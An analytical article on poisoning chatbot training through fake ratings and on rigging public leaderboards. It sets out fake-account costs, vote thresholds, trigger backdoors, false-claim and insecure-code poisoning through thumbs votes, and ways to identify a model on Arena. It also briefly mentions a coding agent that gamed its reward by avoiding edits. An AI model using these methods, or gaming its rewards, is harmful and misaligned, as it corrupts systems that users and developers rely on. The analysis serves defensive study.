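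Governments can push prices up. The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID. The United Kingdom passed a law against SIM farms in April 2025. But an attacker can register accounts in whichever country has the cheapest phone numbers. A Facebook account registered in Russia can post about American elections, and a chatbot account registered abroad can presumably rate answers in English, unless the developer checks where its users are.

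### An invented attack

Suppose an attacker on a leaderboard needs 20,000 actions and pays 26 cents per account. According to Huang and colleagues, services that solve CAPTCHAs typically charge per puzzle. Huang and colleagues don't give a price, so the example uses an invented one of $2 per thousand puzzles. Each row adds a defence to the ones above it.

| Defence added | Accounts | Actions | Preparation | Total |
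|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $440 | $440 |
| Login with a phone number | $0.26 | $0 | $440 | $440.26 |
| Limit of 50 actions per account | $104 | $0 | $440 | $544 |
| CAPTCHA for every action | $104 | $40 | $440 | $584 |
| No repeated prompts | $104 | $44,040 | in actions | $44,144 |

Requiring a login does little to stop an attacker unless the site also limits what each account can do. Even then, 400 accounts cost only about $100. A limit of five actions per account would raise the cost to $1,040. A tight limit need not affect most users. The Arena records used by Huang and colleagues contain about 1.67 million votes from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 each. Huang and colleagues suggest setting the limit at, for example, the median honest user's activity, though that would restrict up to half of honest users.

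Most limits apply per day or per hour, so a patient attacker can save money by using fewer accounts over more days. If each account is limited to five actions a day, the attack takes 4,000 accounts for one day or 40 accounts for 100 days, and 40 accounts cost $10.40. This works on a leaderboard that adds up votes over months, but it would work much less well against a developer like Cursor, which has trained its models on ratings from the previous few hours.

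Of the four defences, only refusing repeated prompts seems to hinder an attacker much, and only if the attacker needs a classifier to tell which model wrote an answer. A company promoting its own model doesn't need one. As Huang and colleagues point out, it can log everything the model writes and search the log for Arena's answers, or put a hidden watermark in the text. With all four defences in place, the attack would cost the company about $144. Refusing repeated prompts would also do little to protect a thumbs button, because the attacker already knows which model is answering and only has to reword the prompt.

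### Pranksters, marketers, rivals and states

There are no published figures for what people spend on manipulating chatbot ratings, so the budgets here are inferred from similar activities.

A prankster has an evening and perhaps $20, so even $440 would probably deter most of them. So would the work, since 20,000 actions at two minutes each take one person about 670 hours. But if 4,000 people each use the account they already have, they need only five actions apiece and pay nothing for accounts. The formula is therefore a poor guide to brigading.

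Presumably, a marketing firm can afford any total in the table except perhaps the last, and will keep paying as long as the campaign earns more than it costs. Marketers can already buy similar services cheaply. The University of Cambridge cites a 2022 study in which about ten euros bought 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. As a precedent for such persistence, Vassilev and colleagues report several large campaigns against Gmail's spam filter, in which attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt its training so that later malicious emails would get through.

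A rival AI company could easily afford $44,000. Because it knows its own model, it would find it much easier to promote that model on a leaderboard than to demote a competitor's. The risk that an employee talks, which the formula leaves out, probably matters more than the money. Arena's operators said in Huang and colleagues' paper that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard.

States have the most money and can wait for years. The evidence that they buy fake accounts on the open market is indirect and does not concern chatbots. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of verifying a fake account rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp, which the Cambridge researchers think reflects demand from influence operations. They found no such link for Facebook or Instagram. States often use their own infrastructure, but Anton Dek, the study's lead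 author, suspects they outsource some of the work to this market.

A state or a large company could also hire many real users, whom no test for fake accounts would catch. Huang and colleagues concede that a rich attacker could do this and that stopping it would be almost infeasible. Paying 400 people $20 each to rate a chatbot's answers would cost $8,000. A state might even try to get someone hired by a data supplier, which takes more patience than money.

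### When AI agents run the accounts

People already use generative AI to run fake accounts. The University of Cambridge mentions a study that found 1,140 of them holding automated conversations on X. An AI agent that can operate a browser could also submit fake ratings to a chatbot by writing a plausible question, reading the answer and clicking a rating button.

The biggest saving would be in labour. Suppose an agent writes 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per action, at $5 per million tokens, the highest price in Huang and colleagues' estimate. Each action then costs one cent, so 20,000 actions cost $200, not counting the text the agent reads. At about five cents each, the price of a fake comment, the same number of actions would cost $1,000. If the agent can also solve CAPTCHAs, the attacker doesn't have to pay a fee for solving them.

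Agents may make each account last longer, though they don't make SIM cards cheaper. A simple script sends similar prompts at regular intervals, while an agent can ask about recipes and homework all week and occasionally submit a false rating. If an account could take 500 actions before being detected instead of 50, the attacker would need 40 accounts rather than 400. But the innocent questions also count as actions and cost money, and hundreds of accounts run by the same model may share patterns that a developer could learn to spot.

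A state could always hire people to do this work, so agents probably help it least. They help a prankster most, because the work would previously have taken 670 hours of free time.

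## How many false ratings change a reward model

Accounts are cheap, so the cost of an attack depends mainly on how many false ratings it needs. For two answers to a single question, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the number exactly. Suppose honest users have compared answers A and B n times, and a share p of them chose A. A then has np votes and B has n(1 − p). An attacker adds k votes for B. The scores that best fit these votes differ by the logarithm of the ratio between them:

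rA − rB = log(np / (n(1 − p) + k))

The difference turns negative, and B gets the higher reward, once B has more votes than A. This happens when

k > n(2p − 1)

If 70% of n honest ratings favor A, an attacker needs more than 0.4n false ratings to reverse the scores. That means at least 401 on a topic with 1,000 honest ratings, but only 9 on a topic with 20. Those nine would be 31% of all ratings on the small topic and less than 0.01% of a pool of 100,000. The number of false ratings is called the poisoned count, and their fraction of all ratings is the poisoned share. A developer who watches only the poisoned share of the whole pool could easily miss an attack that has reversed the scores on one topic.

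A topic is also harder to poison when honest users agree. With 20 honest ratings, an attacker needs more than 2 false ratings to put B ahead if 55% of users choose A, and more than 16 if 90% do. An insider who can change existing labels needs half as many changes as an outsider needs new ratings, because each change takes a vote from A and gives it to B.

Reversing the scores may not change the chatbot much. In the small topic, nine false votes put B's reward only 0.07 above A's. Even with a weak penalty for differing from the original model (β = 0.05), the chatbot would give an answer only about 4% of the time if it used to give it 1% of the time.

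The example assumes that the reward model tallies the ratings for each question separately. A real reward model is a language model that learns from all the ratings together, so honest ratings on similar questions can outweigh the false ones, and false ratings can affect questions on which the attacker submitted no ratings. Users also rarely compare the same two answers, because the chatbot writes new ones each time. The false ratings therefore have to favour something that many answers share, such as a brand name. The formula shows why small topics are vulnerable, but experiments are needed to find how many ratings a real attack takes.

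### From the reward model to the chatbot

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) assumed that the attacker was a paid annotator, who writes prompts and chooses between two answers but doesn't write the answers. They used about 42,500 comparisons published by Anthropic, in which annotators had picked the less harmful answer. They chose part of the data at random, added the word SUDO to the end of each prompt in it, and swapped the labels. They wanted to produce a chatbot that refuses harmful requests unless someone types SUDO.

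Poisoning 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the data, cut the accuracy of a reward model built on Meta's Llama-2 7B (2023) from 73% to 43% on prompts with the trigger. Guessing would give 50%, so the reward model now scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so a developer running the usual tests would have seen nothing wrong. A reward model built on the 13B version did no better.

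Corrupting the chatbot took ten times as many poisoned comparisons as corrupting the reward model. Rando and Tramèr trained chatbots against the poisoned reward models with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common method for this step. The backdoor appeared in the chatbots only when the researchers had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100.

The difference probably arises because the chatbot writes its own answers during PPO, so a harmful answer can earn a reward only if the chatbot produces one. More poisoned comparisons help the attack by making the reward model more confident in its wrong scores. They also give the chatbot more prompts containing the trigger to train on, because Rando and Tramèr reused the annotators' prompts for PPO.

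The attack also worked at a 3% poisoning rate if the attacker poisoned only prompts about murder, but the backdoor then had little effect on other harmful topics. Running PPO over the data twice also made the attack work at 3%, though the backdoor was weaker than with a single pass at 5%.

### Attackers who write the answers

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model praise or criticise one of six targets, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and refugees, without any trigger. Their attacker, who had more power than an annotator, used Google's PaLM 2 to write answers that mentioned the target in the desired tone, then added preference pairs that ranked those answers higher. Other pairs taught the reward model to penalise mentions in the wrong tone.

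The researchers poisoned two data sets of preference pairs. They added 3,500 pairs (1%) to a set of 349,000 based on Reddit votes, and 2,000 (4.6%) to a set of 44,000 from Anthropic. They then trained FLAN-T5, an older Google model, in three rounds. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each prompt and was trained on the one with the highest reward.

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the share of answers mentioning the target in the intended tone kept rising and reached at least 10%. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve attempts at praise, at least 95% of the answers praised the target, even when the question was unrelated, which a developer would notice quickly. Criticism was harder to induce, and in five cases it appeared in no more than 3% of answers.

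These results also depend on the attacker poisoning the data used for supervised fine-tuning. In this stage, which usually comes before training against a reward model, a model learns to copy sample answers. The attacker's answers taught it to mention the target before the reward model scored anything. Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that poisoning the reward model alone would work only if the unpoisoned model already mentioned the target, in the right tone, in more than about 5% of its answers. Coca-Cola might meet that condition in a conversation about soft drinks, but a new mattress brand almost certainly wouldn't.

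### Choosing which labels to flip

An attacker who can see the whole data set can look for the labels that most affect the reward model. *RLHFPoison* (2023) describes a way to make a chatbot write longer answers. The attacker finds pairs in which flipping the label would favour the longer answer, and drops those whose two answers get very different scores from a clean reward model. The attacker then flips the labels on the remaining pairs whose answers differ most in length. Leaving out the clear-cut pairs limits the damage to the reward model's general accuracy, which makes the attack harder to notice. Baumgärtner and colleagues report that the finished chatbot did write longer replies.

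Attackers can get by with far fewer false ratings if they choose carefully which ones to falsify. The attacks in Wu and colleagues' *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (2024) needed to flip only 0.3% of the labels, according to *SAFER* (2025), a study of the internal features of reward models. Some of these attacks estimate how much each label affects training, and others rank examples by their distance from the target. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, by contrast, poisoning the most harmful conversations worked about as well on the reward model as poisoning random ones. Their trigger was a word that appeared nowhere else in the data, so it may not have mattered much which conversations carried it.

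The attacker could be the company that runs the training software. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a platform that finds the comparisons on a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels. In the worked example, where 70% of users choose A, switching slightly more than a fifth of the topic's labels from A to B would give B the majority.

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) mathematically analyzes which labels an attacker should flip to poison DPO. It uses a simplified setting where each flipped label shifts the training by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The attacker has to find a set of flips whose shifts add up to the desired change. Such a set may not exist, because the attacker can flip only existing labels, and determining whether one exists is computationally hard in general.

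They also proved a lower bound on the number of flips an attacker needs. It equals the honest data's pull away from the attacker's target, divided by the largest push that one flip can give. For a single pair of answers, the same reasoning gives n(2p − 1)/2 flips, the insider's number from the worked example.

### Tests on newer models

DPO seems easier to poison than training with a separate reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024) planted harmful backdoors through DPO by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data, according to *SAFER*. DPO makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely whether or not the chatbot would have written it, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the chatbot to produce a harmful answer.

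Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, compared the two methods on Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. They used the same Anthropic data as Rando and Tramèr, and their trigger was an ordinary sentence, "I need an honest answer, no games." They counted an attack as successful when the chatbot gave a harmful answer to a harmful question that contained the trigger.

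With DPO, poisoning 2% of the pairs made the attack succeed every time, and 1.5% made it succeed 92.8% of the time. With PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on the chatbot.

Sanderson and colleagues then also poisoned the fine-tuning data, which included 4,500 examples of the model refusing harmful requests. They replaced some of the refusals with harmful answers. With PPO, neither form of poisoning was enough on its own, but the two together succeeded on the larger models. (The attack failed on the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, although the paper is inconsistent about which model produced some of the PPO results.) Clean preference tuning had apparently only deactivated the backdoor planted during fine-tuning, though it had seemed to remove it.

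With DPO, poisoning both stages also saved the attacker some work. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs gave a 100% success rate, compared with 92.8% for poisoning 1.5% of the pairs alone. Sanderson and colleagues describe this as splitting a fixed budget, but the two percentages refer to data sets of different sizes. If they used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs, the split attack took about 450 poisoned examples and the pairs-only attack about 640. However, the split attack requires the attacker to be able to write sample answers for the fine-tuning data.

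The PPO result seems to conflict with that of Rando and Tramèr, who had also left poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data but wrote that their attack works without them. The results may differ because Sanderson and colleagues first trained their models on thousands of refusals, which would make harmful answers rarer during PPO. The two experiments also used different models. Until someone repeats both with the same models and fine-tuning data, 5% is an uncertain estimate of what it takes to poison a chatbot through its reward model alone.

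Some current training uses rule-based rewards, where a program checks the answer. Sanderson and colleagues point out that this training uses no preference labels that an attacker could falsify. It works for mathematics, but not for qualities a program can't check, such as whether an answer about grief was kind.

### Poisoned count or poisoned share

The difficulty of an attack depends greatly on whether it requires a fixed number of false ratings or a fixed share of all ratings. Suppose each account costs 26 cents and can submit 50 ratings. Submitting 2,100 false ratings takes 42 accounts and about $11. Supplying 5% of a pool of ten million takes 500,000 ratings, which requires 10,000 accounts and $2,600. A company can afford either, but 10,000 accounts are much harder to hide than 42.

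The best evidence that the number of poisoned documents matters comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, using text that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Clean training text increased in proportion to model size, so the largest models had more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

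The same thing happened in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They conclude that researchers should measure poisoning by the number of poisoned examples, and that attacks get easier as training sets grow, because there are more places to insert the same small number of examples.

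Rando and Tramèr came to the opposite conclusion about ratings, that their results suggest the share of poisoned data matters more than the count. Two passes at 3% showed the chatbot more poisoned prompts in total than one pass at 5%, but produced a weaker backdoor. This is weak evidence, because the second pass only repeated the same prompts. They also never changed the amount of clean data, so the count and the share always rose together.

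The worked example suggests how both sides could be right. In the formula, n is the number of honest ratings on the question under attack. Honest users almost never type an attacker's secret trigger, so for such an attack n is close to zero however large the pool becomes. In Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, the extra clean data were harmless instructions, which did not contradict the poisoned examples. Refusals of harmful questions might have counteracted the attack, but they were matched in number to the poisoned examples and so did not grow with the rest of the data.

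An attacker who wants to change what a chatbot tells everyone about mattresses has to outvote honest raters. If the pool of ratings grows tenfold and questions about mattresses grow with it, 20 honest ratings on mattresses become 200, and the attacker needs more than 80 false ones instead of more than 8, which is the same share. If the growth comes entirely from questions about cooking, the attacker still needs more than 8. The useful measure is therefore the share of false ratings on the topic, which a developer can't work out from the size of the pool.

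Theory fits this picture but doesn't settle the dispute. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculated how many invented preference pairs are enough to impose a chosen behaviour on a simplified model. That number grows in proportion to the amount of clean data. Yang and colleagues overstate this result when they write that an attacker needs that many pairs. Nika and colleagues show only that this many is enough, and their lower bound for DPO weakens as the clean data grow, until it rules out nothing. If the honest data already favour what the attacker wants, the attacker may need no false pairs at all. Yang and colleagues' own minimum rises with the clean data, but only to the extent that those data conflict with the target behaviour.

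Baumgärtner and colleagues' results weakly suggest that the number of poisoned examples matters for ratings too. After poisoning, their reward models scored the planted answer above the answer people had originally preferred in about 90% of cases on the Reddit data and 88% on the Anthropic data, although the poisoned share was almost five times smaller on Reddit. But the clean Reddit model already favoured such answers 65% of the time, compared with 22% for the clean Anthropic model, so the attacker had less to change on Reddit.

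PoisonBench, a 2024 set of tests by Fu and colleagues, measured the effect of the share of false ratings across many models. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the relationship as log-linear. If the term has its usual meaning, going from 0.5% to 1% adds as much to the effect as going from 5% to 10%, so the first few false ratings do the most damage. This result doesn't show what would happen if the share fell because the developer had collected more clean data.

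An attack with 250 false ratings would probably not work as well as one with 250 poisoned documents. A document contains the exact words for the model to learn, while a rating only marks which of two existing answers is better. DPO is closer to fine-tuning in this respect, so Souly and colleagues' result seems more likely to apply to DPO than to training with a reward model. Later training can also weaken a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened theirs, and their attacks on the initial training did not survive the later stages.

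A good test would keep the number of false preference pairs fixed and add honest ones, using unrelated questions in one run and questions on the topic under attack in another. Souly and colleagues say that earlier studies of poisoned fine-tuning and preference data, including Rando and Tramèr's and PoisonBench, did not vary the mixture this way.

### Why the published thresholds differ

Much of the range from 0.3% to 5% comes from differences in what the researchers attacked. A small share of false ratings is enough when the attacker uses a hidden trigger, chooses the labels carefully or needs to corrupt only the reward model. The share needed tends to be higher when the false ratings have to outweigh honest ones, or when the change has to survive the chatbot's training.

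The studies also define success differently. One attack by Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of the refusals and 0.5% of the preference pairs, and the model then gave harmful answers to 60.8% of the triggered questions. Sanderson and colleagues treat this as falling short, but it is well above the 10% that Baumgärtner and colleagues required.

None of these experiments shows that an attacker could get the necessary access. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of poisoned preference data for image generators, states that access to the crowdworkers who supply the ratings is an assumption. An ordinary user would have less control than any of the attackers in the table. The counts of preference pairs for Sanderson and colleagues assume that they used the full Anthropic set.

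| Study and model | What the attacker controls | Poisoned share and count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr: reward model, Llama-2 7B | Prompts and labels | 0.5%, 212 pairs | Accuracy with the trigger falls from 73% to 43% |
| Rando and Tramèr: chatbot trained with PPO, Llama-2 7B and 13B | Prompts and labels; some poisoned fine-tuning data | 5%, about 2,100 pairs | The trigger unlocks harmful answers |
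| Baumgärtner and colleagues: FLAN-T5, Reddit data | Answers and labels; some fine-tuning data | 1%, 3,500 pairs | Reward model favours planted answers in 90% of cases, up from 65% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues: FLAN-T5, Anthropic data | Answers and labels; some fine-tuning data | 4.6%, 2,000 pairs | Reward model favours planted answers in 88% of cases, up from 22% |
| Sanderson and colleagues: chatbot trained with DPO, Qwen3 1.7B | Prompts and labels | 2%, about 850 pairs | Harmful answers to all triggered questions |
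| Sanderson and colleagues: chatbot trained with PPO | Prompts and labels | 5%, about 2,100 pairs | Almost no effect |
| Souly and colleagues: models trained from scratch, 600M to 13B | Whole documents | 0.0035% to 0.00016%, 250 documents | The trigger produces gibberish at every size |

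## Teaching a model false claims through ordinary chat and votes

Most of the attackers in these experiments could change the training data directly, by relabeling stored comparisons or writing the preferred answers themselves. *LLM Hypnosis*, released in 2025 by Hilel and colleagues from MIT and IBM, tests an attacker with an ordinary account who can only send prompts and rate the answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A 2026 revision for a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, added a second training method and tests in which the model answers in its own words.

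Hilel and colleagues argue that two limits that make this kind of attacker seem fairly harmless don't offer much protection. The first is that the attacker can reward only what the model has already written. The second is that a model talked into writing something false might learn to do so only in similarly strange conversations.

### How the attack works

The attacker picks a false claim and a question that other people might ask. They tell the model to choose at random between an ordinary answer and the false one. They give a thumbs-up if the false answer appears and can give a thumbs-down if the ordinary one does, so either result helps the attack. When the developer trains on these ratings, the model shifts towards the false answer, even for people who ask the question normally.

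If the attacker orders the model to repeat the claim, it will do so nearly every time, and a thumbs-up will teach it little because the vote can't make a near-certain answer much more likely. If the model never makes the claim, the attacker has no answer to reward and the model learns nothing.

To put rough numbers on this, suppose the model gives the false answer with probability q, and training raises the logarithm of the odds by a small amount d. The probability then rises by about q(1 − q)d. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when q is 50%, but only about 0.01 when q is 99% or 1%, so the same push has about 25 times less effect. (Real training also varies the size of the push, so this is only a sketch.)

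In the workshop poster by Hilel and colleagues, Zephyr-7B gave the false answer 68% of the time when prompted this way, Qwen 2.5 did so 47% of the time, and GPT-5 43%. All three rates are close enough to 50% for the attack to work well. The GPT-5 result shows that the prompting works on a large commercial model, but the researchers could not train GPT-5 on the resulting ratings.

The effect also has to carry over from the attacker's odd prompt to the plain question. An attacker can make this more likely by including the plain question in the prompt, so that the two inputs are more alike.

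### Multiple-choice results

Hilel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open 7-billion-parameter model, using KTO, the method that learns from individual thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They mixed the attacker's ratings with ordinary examples from the public data set UltraFeedback. A training run took less than an hour on one high-end graphics processor. They then showed the model two statements, one false and one from an unpoisoned model, and asked it which was correct.

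One false claim was that an invented animal called the Wag lives in the African jungle. Training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, raised how often the model chose the false claim from 5% to between 51% and 65%. Guessing would give 50%, so at the lower end the attack had removed the model's preference for the ordinary answer without giving it a clear preference for the false one.

The attack worked better with false financial news, which included stories about a 9% one-day fall in the S&P 500 and an emergency rise of 1.5 percentage points in American interest rates. The model chose the false news in 80.7% of cases after poisoning, up from 34% before. With only 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, it still chose the false news in 73% of cases. Those 100 ratings would cost the attacker 52 cents if each account costs 26 cents and can submit 50 ratings.

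The multiple-choice test may exaggerate what the model learned about the news. In the Federal Reserve example, the alternative to the false headline was a general sentence about the bank's tools, and that sentence doesn't contradict the headline. A model could choose the headline because it sounds more specific.

The researchers conclude that the number of malicious ratings matters more than their share, and that ordinary data can even help the false claims generalise. Their result with 100 poisoned examples is evidence that unrelated clean data doesn't protect a model much. But UltraFeedback presumably contains few examples about these invented market events, so little in it would have contradicted the false claims. On a live chatbot, a false story about a market crash would probably attract questions and thumbs-down ratings from people who knew it was false, while one about an invented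 animal would not.

### Open answers

Most people ask a chatbot questions without offering it two answers to choose from. When Hilel and colleagues tested the model this way, it rarely stated the false claims, though it usually picked them from a list. The invented facts hardly appeared until 5,000 of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, and even then they appeared in only 16% of answers. The poster gives lower rates at large training volumes, 11% for invented facts and 8% for false news, but a higher multiple-choice rate for false news, 86.7%. The two sets of figures may come from different runs.

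The gap makes sense if training multiplies the odds of the false answer. Suppose that before training, the model picked the false answer 5% of the time in a two-way choice, which is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying those odds by 30 raises the rate to about 61%. But if the model gave that answer in one in a million open replies before training, the same multiplier raises the rate to only about 30 in a million.

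Another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, scored each open answer for repeating the false claim (70% of the total) and for subtler influence, such as an unexplained negative tone (30%). An answer needed a total of at least 0.4 out of 1 to count as poisoned. Subtle influence alone could contribute at most 0.3, so the low rates don't rule out milder effects.

The multiple-choice and open-answer tests also used differently trained models. For open answers, the researchers lowered the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, and went through the data three times instead of once. They did this partly to keep the model from collapsing under KTO. The settings that produced the large multiple-choice effects might therefore have left a chatbot too damaged to release.

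Insecure code was the exception. The attacker rewarded programs that contact a website without checking that the site is genuine, which can let someone intercept the data. This flaw appeared in 60% of open answers. In the 2025 version of the study, poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples raised the rate from at most 3% to 53%. The attack probably works better here because the insecure program differs from a normal one by a single setting. The model can already write the rest, and doesn't have to bring up a strange claim unprompted. The measurement is also more reliable, since a simple program can check for the setting.

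### Which claims hold up

According to the abstract of the revised study, a single user can cause "persistent, system-wide changes" using only prompts and votes. The changes are system-wide because they alter the model itself, so they outlast the attacker's conversation. In the experiments, ratings alone also shifted a small model's choice between two answers, including answers about things it had never encountered. Scores on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge, barely changed, so a developer who relied on such tests would miss the attack.

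The insecure code result is the strongest, because the insecure code appeared in the model's own answers and would matter to people who use the model for work. The evidence supports only a weak form of the claim that votes can insert new facts. The model came to favour the invented facts when it saw them, but it seldom stated them itself, and it did so even 16% of the time only when half of the training set was poisoned.

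The evidence that a single user could teach a model false claims is weaker. One person could submit 200 ratings, but Hilel and colleagues mostly poisoned 10% to 40% of their examples. At 50 ratings per account, reaching 10% of a pool of a million ratings would take 2,000 accounts. If the number of poisoned ratings matters more than their share of the pool, as the news result suggests, a few accounts might be enough.

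The researchers also did not test the attack against a production filter. Meta discards near-duplicate prompts, which could remove much of an attack that repeats the same template, unless the attacker reworded it each time. In the 2025 version, the researchers acknowledged that AI companies' private filters might already stop the attack.

They also claim that the weakness isn't specific to KTO, because the effects persist under DPO. But the effects under DPO were small, so the evidence is weak. The DPO attacks that needed only 1.5% to 2% of the preference pairs relied on a trigger sentence and on harmful answers already in the data. An outsider who first has to get the model to write the false answer may have a harder time.

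Nobody seems to have tested the attack on a chatbot trained against a separate reward model. Such a chatbot might rarely write the false claim during training, which would be a problem for the attacker. But the attacker's prompts get the model to write the false claim about half the time, so they could solve this problem if the developer reused them at that stage.

### Larger models and developers' replies

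No independent team appears to have published a replication, or a test of the full attack on a much larger model. Experiments with stronger attackers give some reason to think that size alone won't protect a model. Souly and colleagues needed the same number of documents, 250, to poison models of every size they tested, up to 13 billion parameters. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), where the attacker supplied the training examples, poisoning changed how the model treated more of the 30 targeted public figures at 27 billion parameters than at 4 or 12 billion. The strength of the effect was erratic, though, and a larger model might be better at recognising manipulative prompts.

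Hilel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they had contacted major AI companies to help them address the problem. No company appears to have replied publicly, so outsiders don't know whether the companies reproduced the attack, had already blocked it, or don't train on user votes in a way that makes it possible.

### Assistants that learn from users' reactions

Researchers are developing ways to train chatbots on users' follow-up messages, which would remove the need for rating buttons. In the method from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the model recalculates how likely each word of its answer is, this time with the user's follow-up included in its input. Training then moves the original model towards these revised probabilities. If a user asks when a shop opened, gets the answer 1987 and replies that it was 1978, the model will probably rate 1978 as more likely once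 the correction is in its input, and training will make it more likely to give that date the first time. Training this way on conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, improved models' results on standard tests.

A dishonest correction could presumably teach the model just as an honest one does. It would also give the attacker more control than a thumbs button, because they could type the false claim themselves instead of having to get the model to produce it by chance. If the model has already learned the correct information, the false follow-up would change its answer less, so the method would offer some protection, but little on obscure topics.

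*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that trains AI agents while people use them. It uses people's replies, corrections and explicit ratings, and the output of programs the agents run, to produce both a judgement of how well the agent did and a direction for improvement. If a personal agent learns only from its owner, an owner who lies to it harms nobody else. The danger arises when a developer pools reactions from many people, or when the agent learns from a website or program that someone else controls.

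Some models change during a conversation. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* that users can exploit these changes to weaken a model's safeguards. However, the changes end with the session, and screening incoming messages flagged every attack.

The coding agent Composer is the clearest example of a commercial product that learns from its users this quickly. Jackson and colleagues write that each update draws on billions of tokens of user interactions, but they don't discuss malicious users. In a test of updated versions, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

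Hilel and colleagues' result with insecure code suggests how someone might attack an agent like this. If keeping an edit counts in its favour, an attacker could ask for code in a way that sometimes produces the flaw, then keep the flawed versions and reject the others. Honest users might keep the flawed versions too, because a program that skips the security check usually runs normally.

Large updates make this harder. Jackson and colleagues say the training signal is noisy and that they need large batches to see progress, so a few hundred false reactions would be a tiny part of any one update. Testing for this particular flaw before release would also catch it.

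Composer has already learned unwanted behavior without anyone attacking it. It once learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the agent was making fewer edits, and changed the reward. A flaw that appeared only when users asked for code to contact a website would hardly change the total number of edits, so this kind of monitoring would probably miss it.

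## Vote rigging and score gaming on public leaderboards

A false vote on a leaderboard affects the published scores directly, without any training. This also makes rigging easier to study than attacks on a chatbot's training. Arena, the best-known public leaderboard for chatbots, has released about 1.7 million past votes, so researchers can add false votes to a copy and recalculate the ranking without affecting the real site.

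### How Arena ranks chatbots

A visitor to Arena types a prompt and gets answers from two models that the site picks at random. Arena reveals which models wrote the answers only after the visitor votes for the better one or calls a tie.

Arena ranks models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to all the votes at once. These scores take the strength of each model's opponents into account, whereas a plain win rate would favour models that happened to draw weak opponents. Arena reports the scores on a scale like the one for chess ratings.

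On this scale, as Min and colleagues define it, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties. With a 10-point lead it should win only 51.4%, so a model can rank several places above another without most visitors noticing a difference.

The main obstacle to rigging is that voters don't know whose answers they are reading. If a thousand fans of one company vote on Arena but can't tell its answers from anyone else's, their votes will help its competitors about as often as they help the company. People who brigade a product on a shopping site don't face this obstacle, because the product's name is on the page.

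### Recognising a model by its words

An attacker can try asking the model what it is. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues found that every model they tested answered "Who are you?" with its own name or its maker's more than 90% of the time. But the answer usually reveals only the model's family, such as Llama, not the exact version. Arena also throws out votes on answers that mention a model's name. An attacker might get around this by asking the model to encode its name.

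Attackers can also identify a model from its choice of words. Huang and colleagues collected 50 answers to the same prompt from a target model and 50 from other models, then trained a simple classifier on how often each word appeared. On ordinary English prompts, it was right about 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the target. A classifier that used only the number of words in the answer was right 67% to 78% of the time. Prompts about maths or code, or in languages other than English, tended to work better, and with the best prompts accuracy passed 95% for most models.

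These figures come from tests in which half of the answers were the target's. The released votes cover 129 models, and on a leaderboard of that size a given model should appear in only about 1.6% of battles, as Arena calls its contests. In 1,000 battles, a detector that is right 95% of the time would spot about 15 of the target's 16 appearances but also raise about 49 false alarms, so most of the attacker's votes would go to the wrong model.

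The stray votes presumably do little harm to the attack, because they are scattered over many models. Huang and colleagues simulated the attack with a 5% error rate, and it still worked. However, the vote counts they report closely match the number of times the target actually appeared, so those counts seem to exclude stray votes. The prompt counts are a better guide to the effort involved.

### How many votes it takes

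Huang and colleagues replayed the 1.7 million votes with a simulated attacker and refitted the scores after every 1,000 interactions. Each interaction is one action in the cost formula. The last column uses a price of $2.20 per interaction, the cost of a classifier for a new prompt.

| Change in rank | False votes | Interactions | Cost if every prompt must be new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 | $39,600 |
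| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 | $453,200 |
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 | $99,000 |
| First to second | 557 | 35,000 | $77,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | $52,800 |

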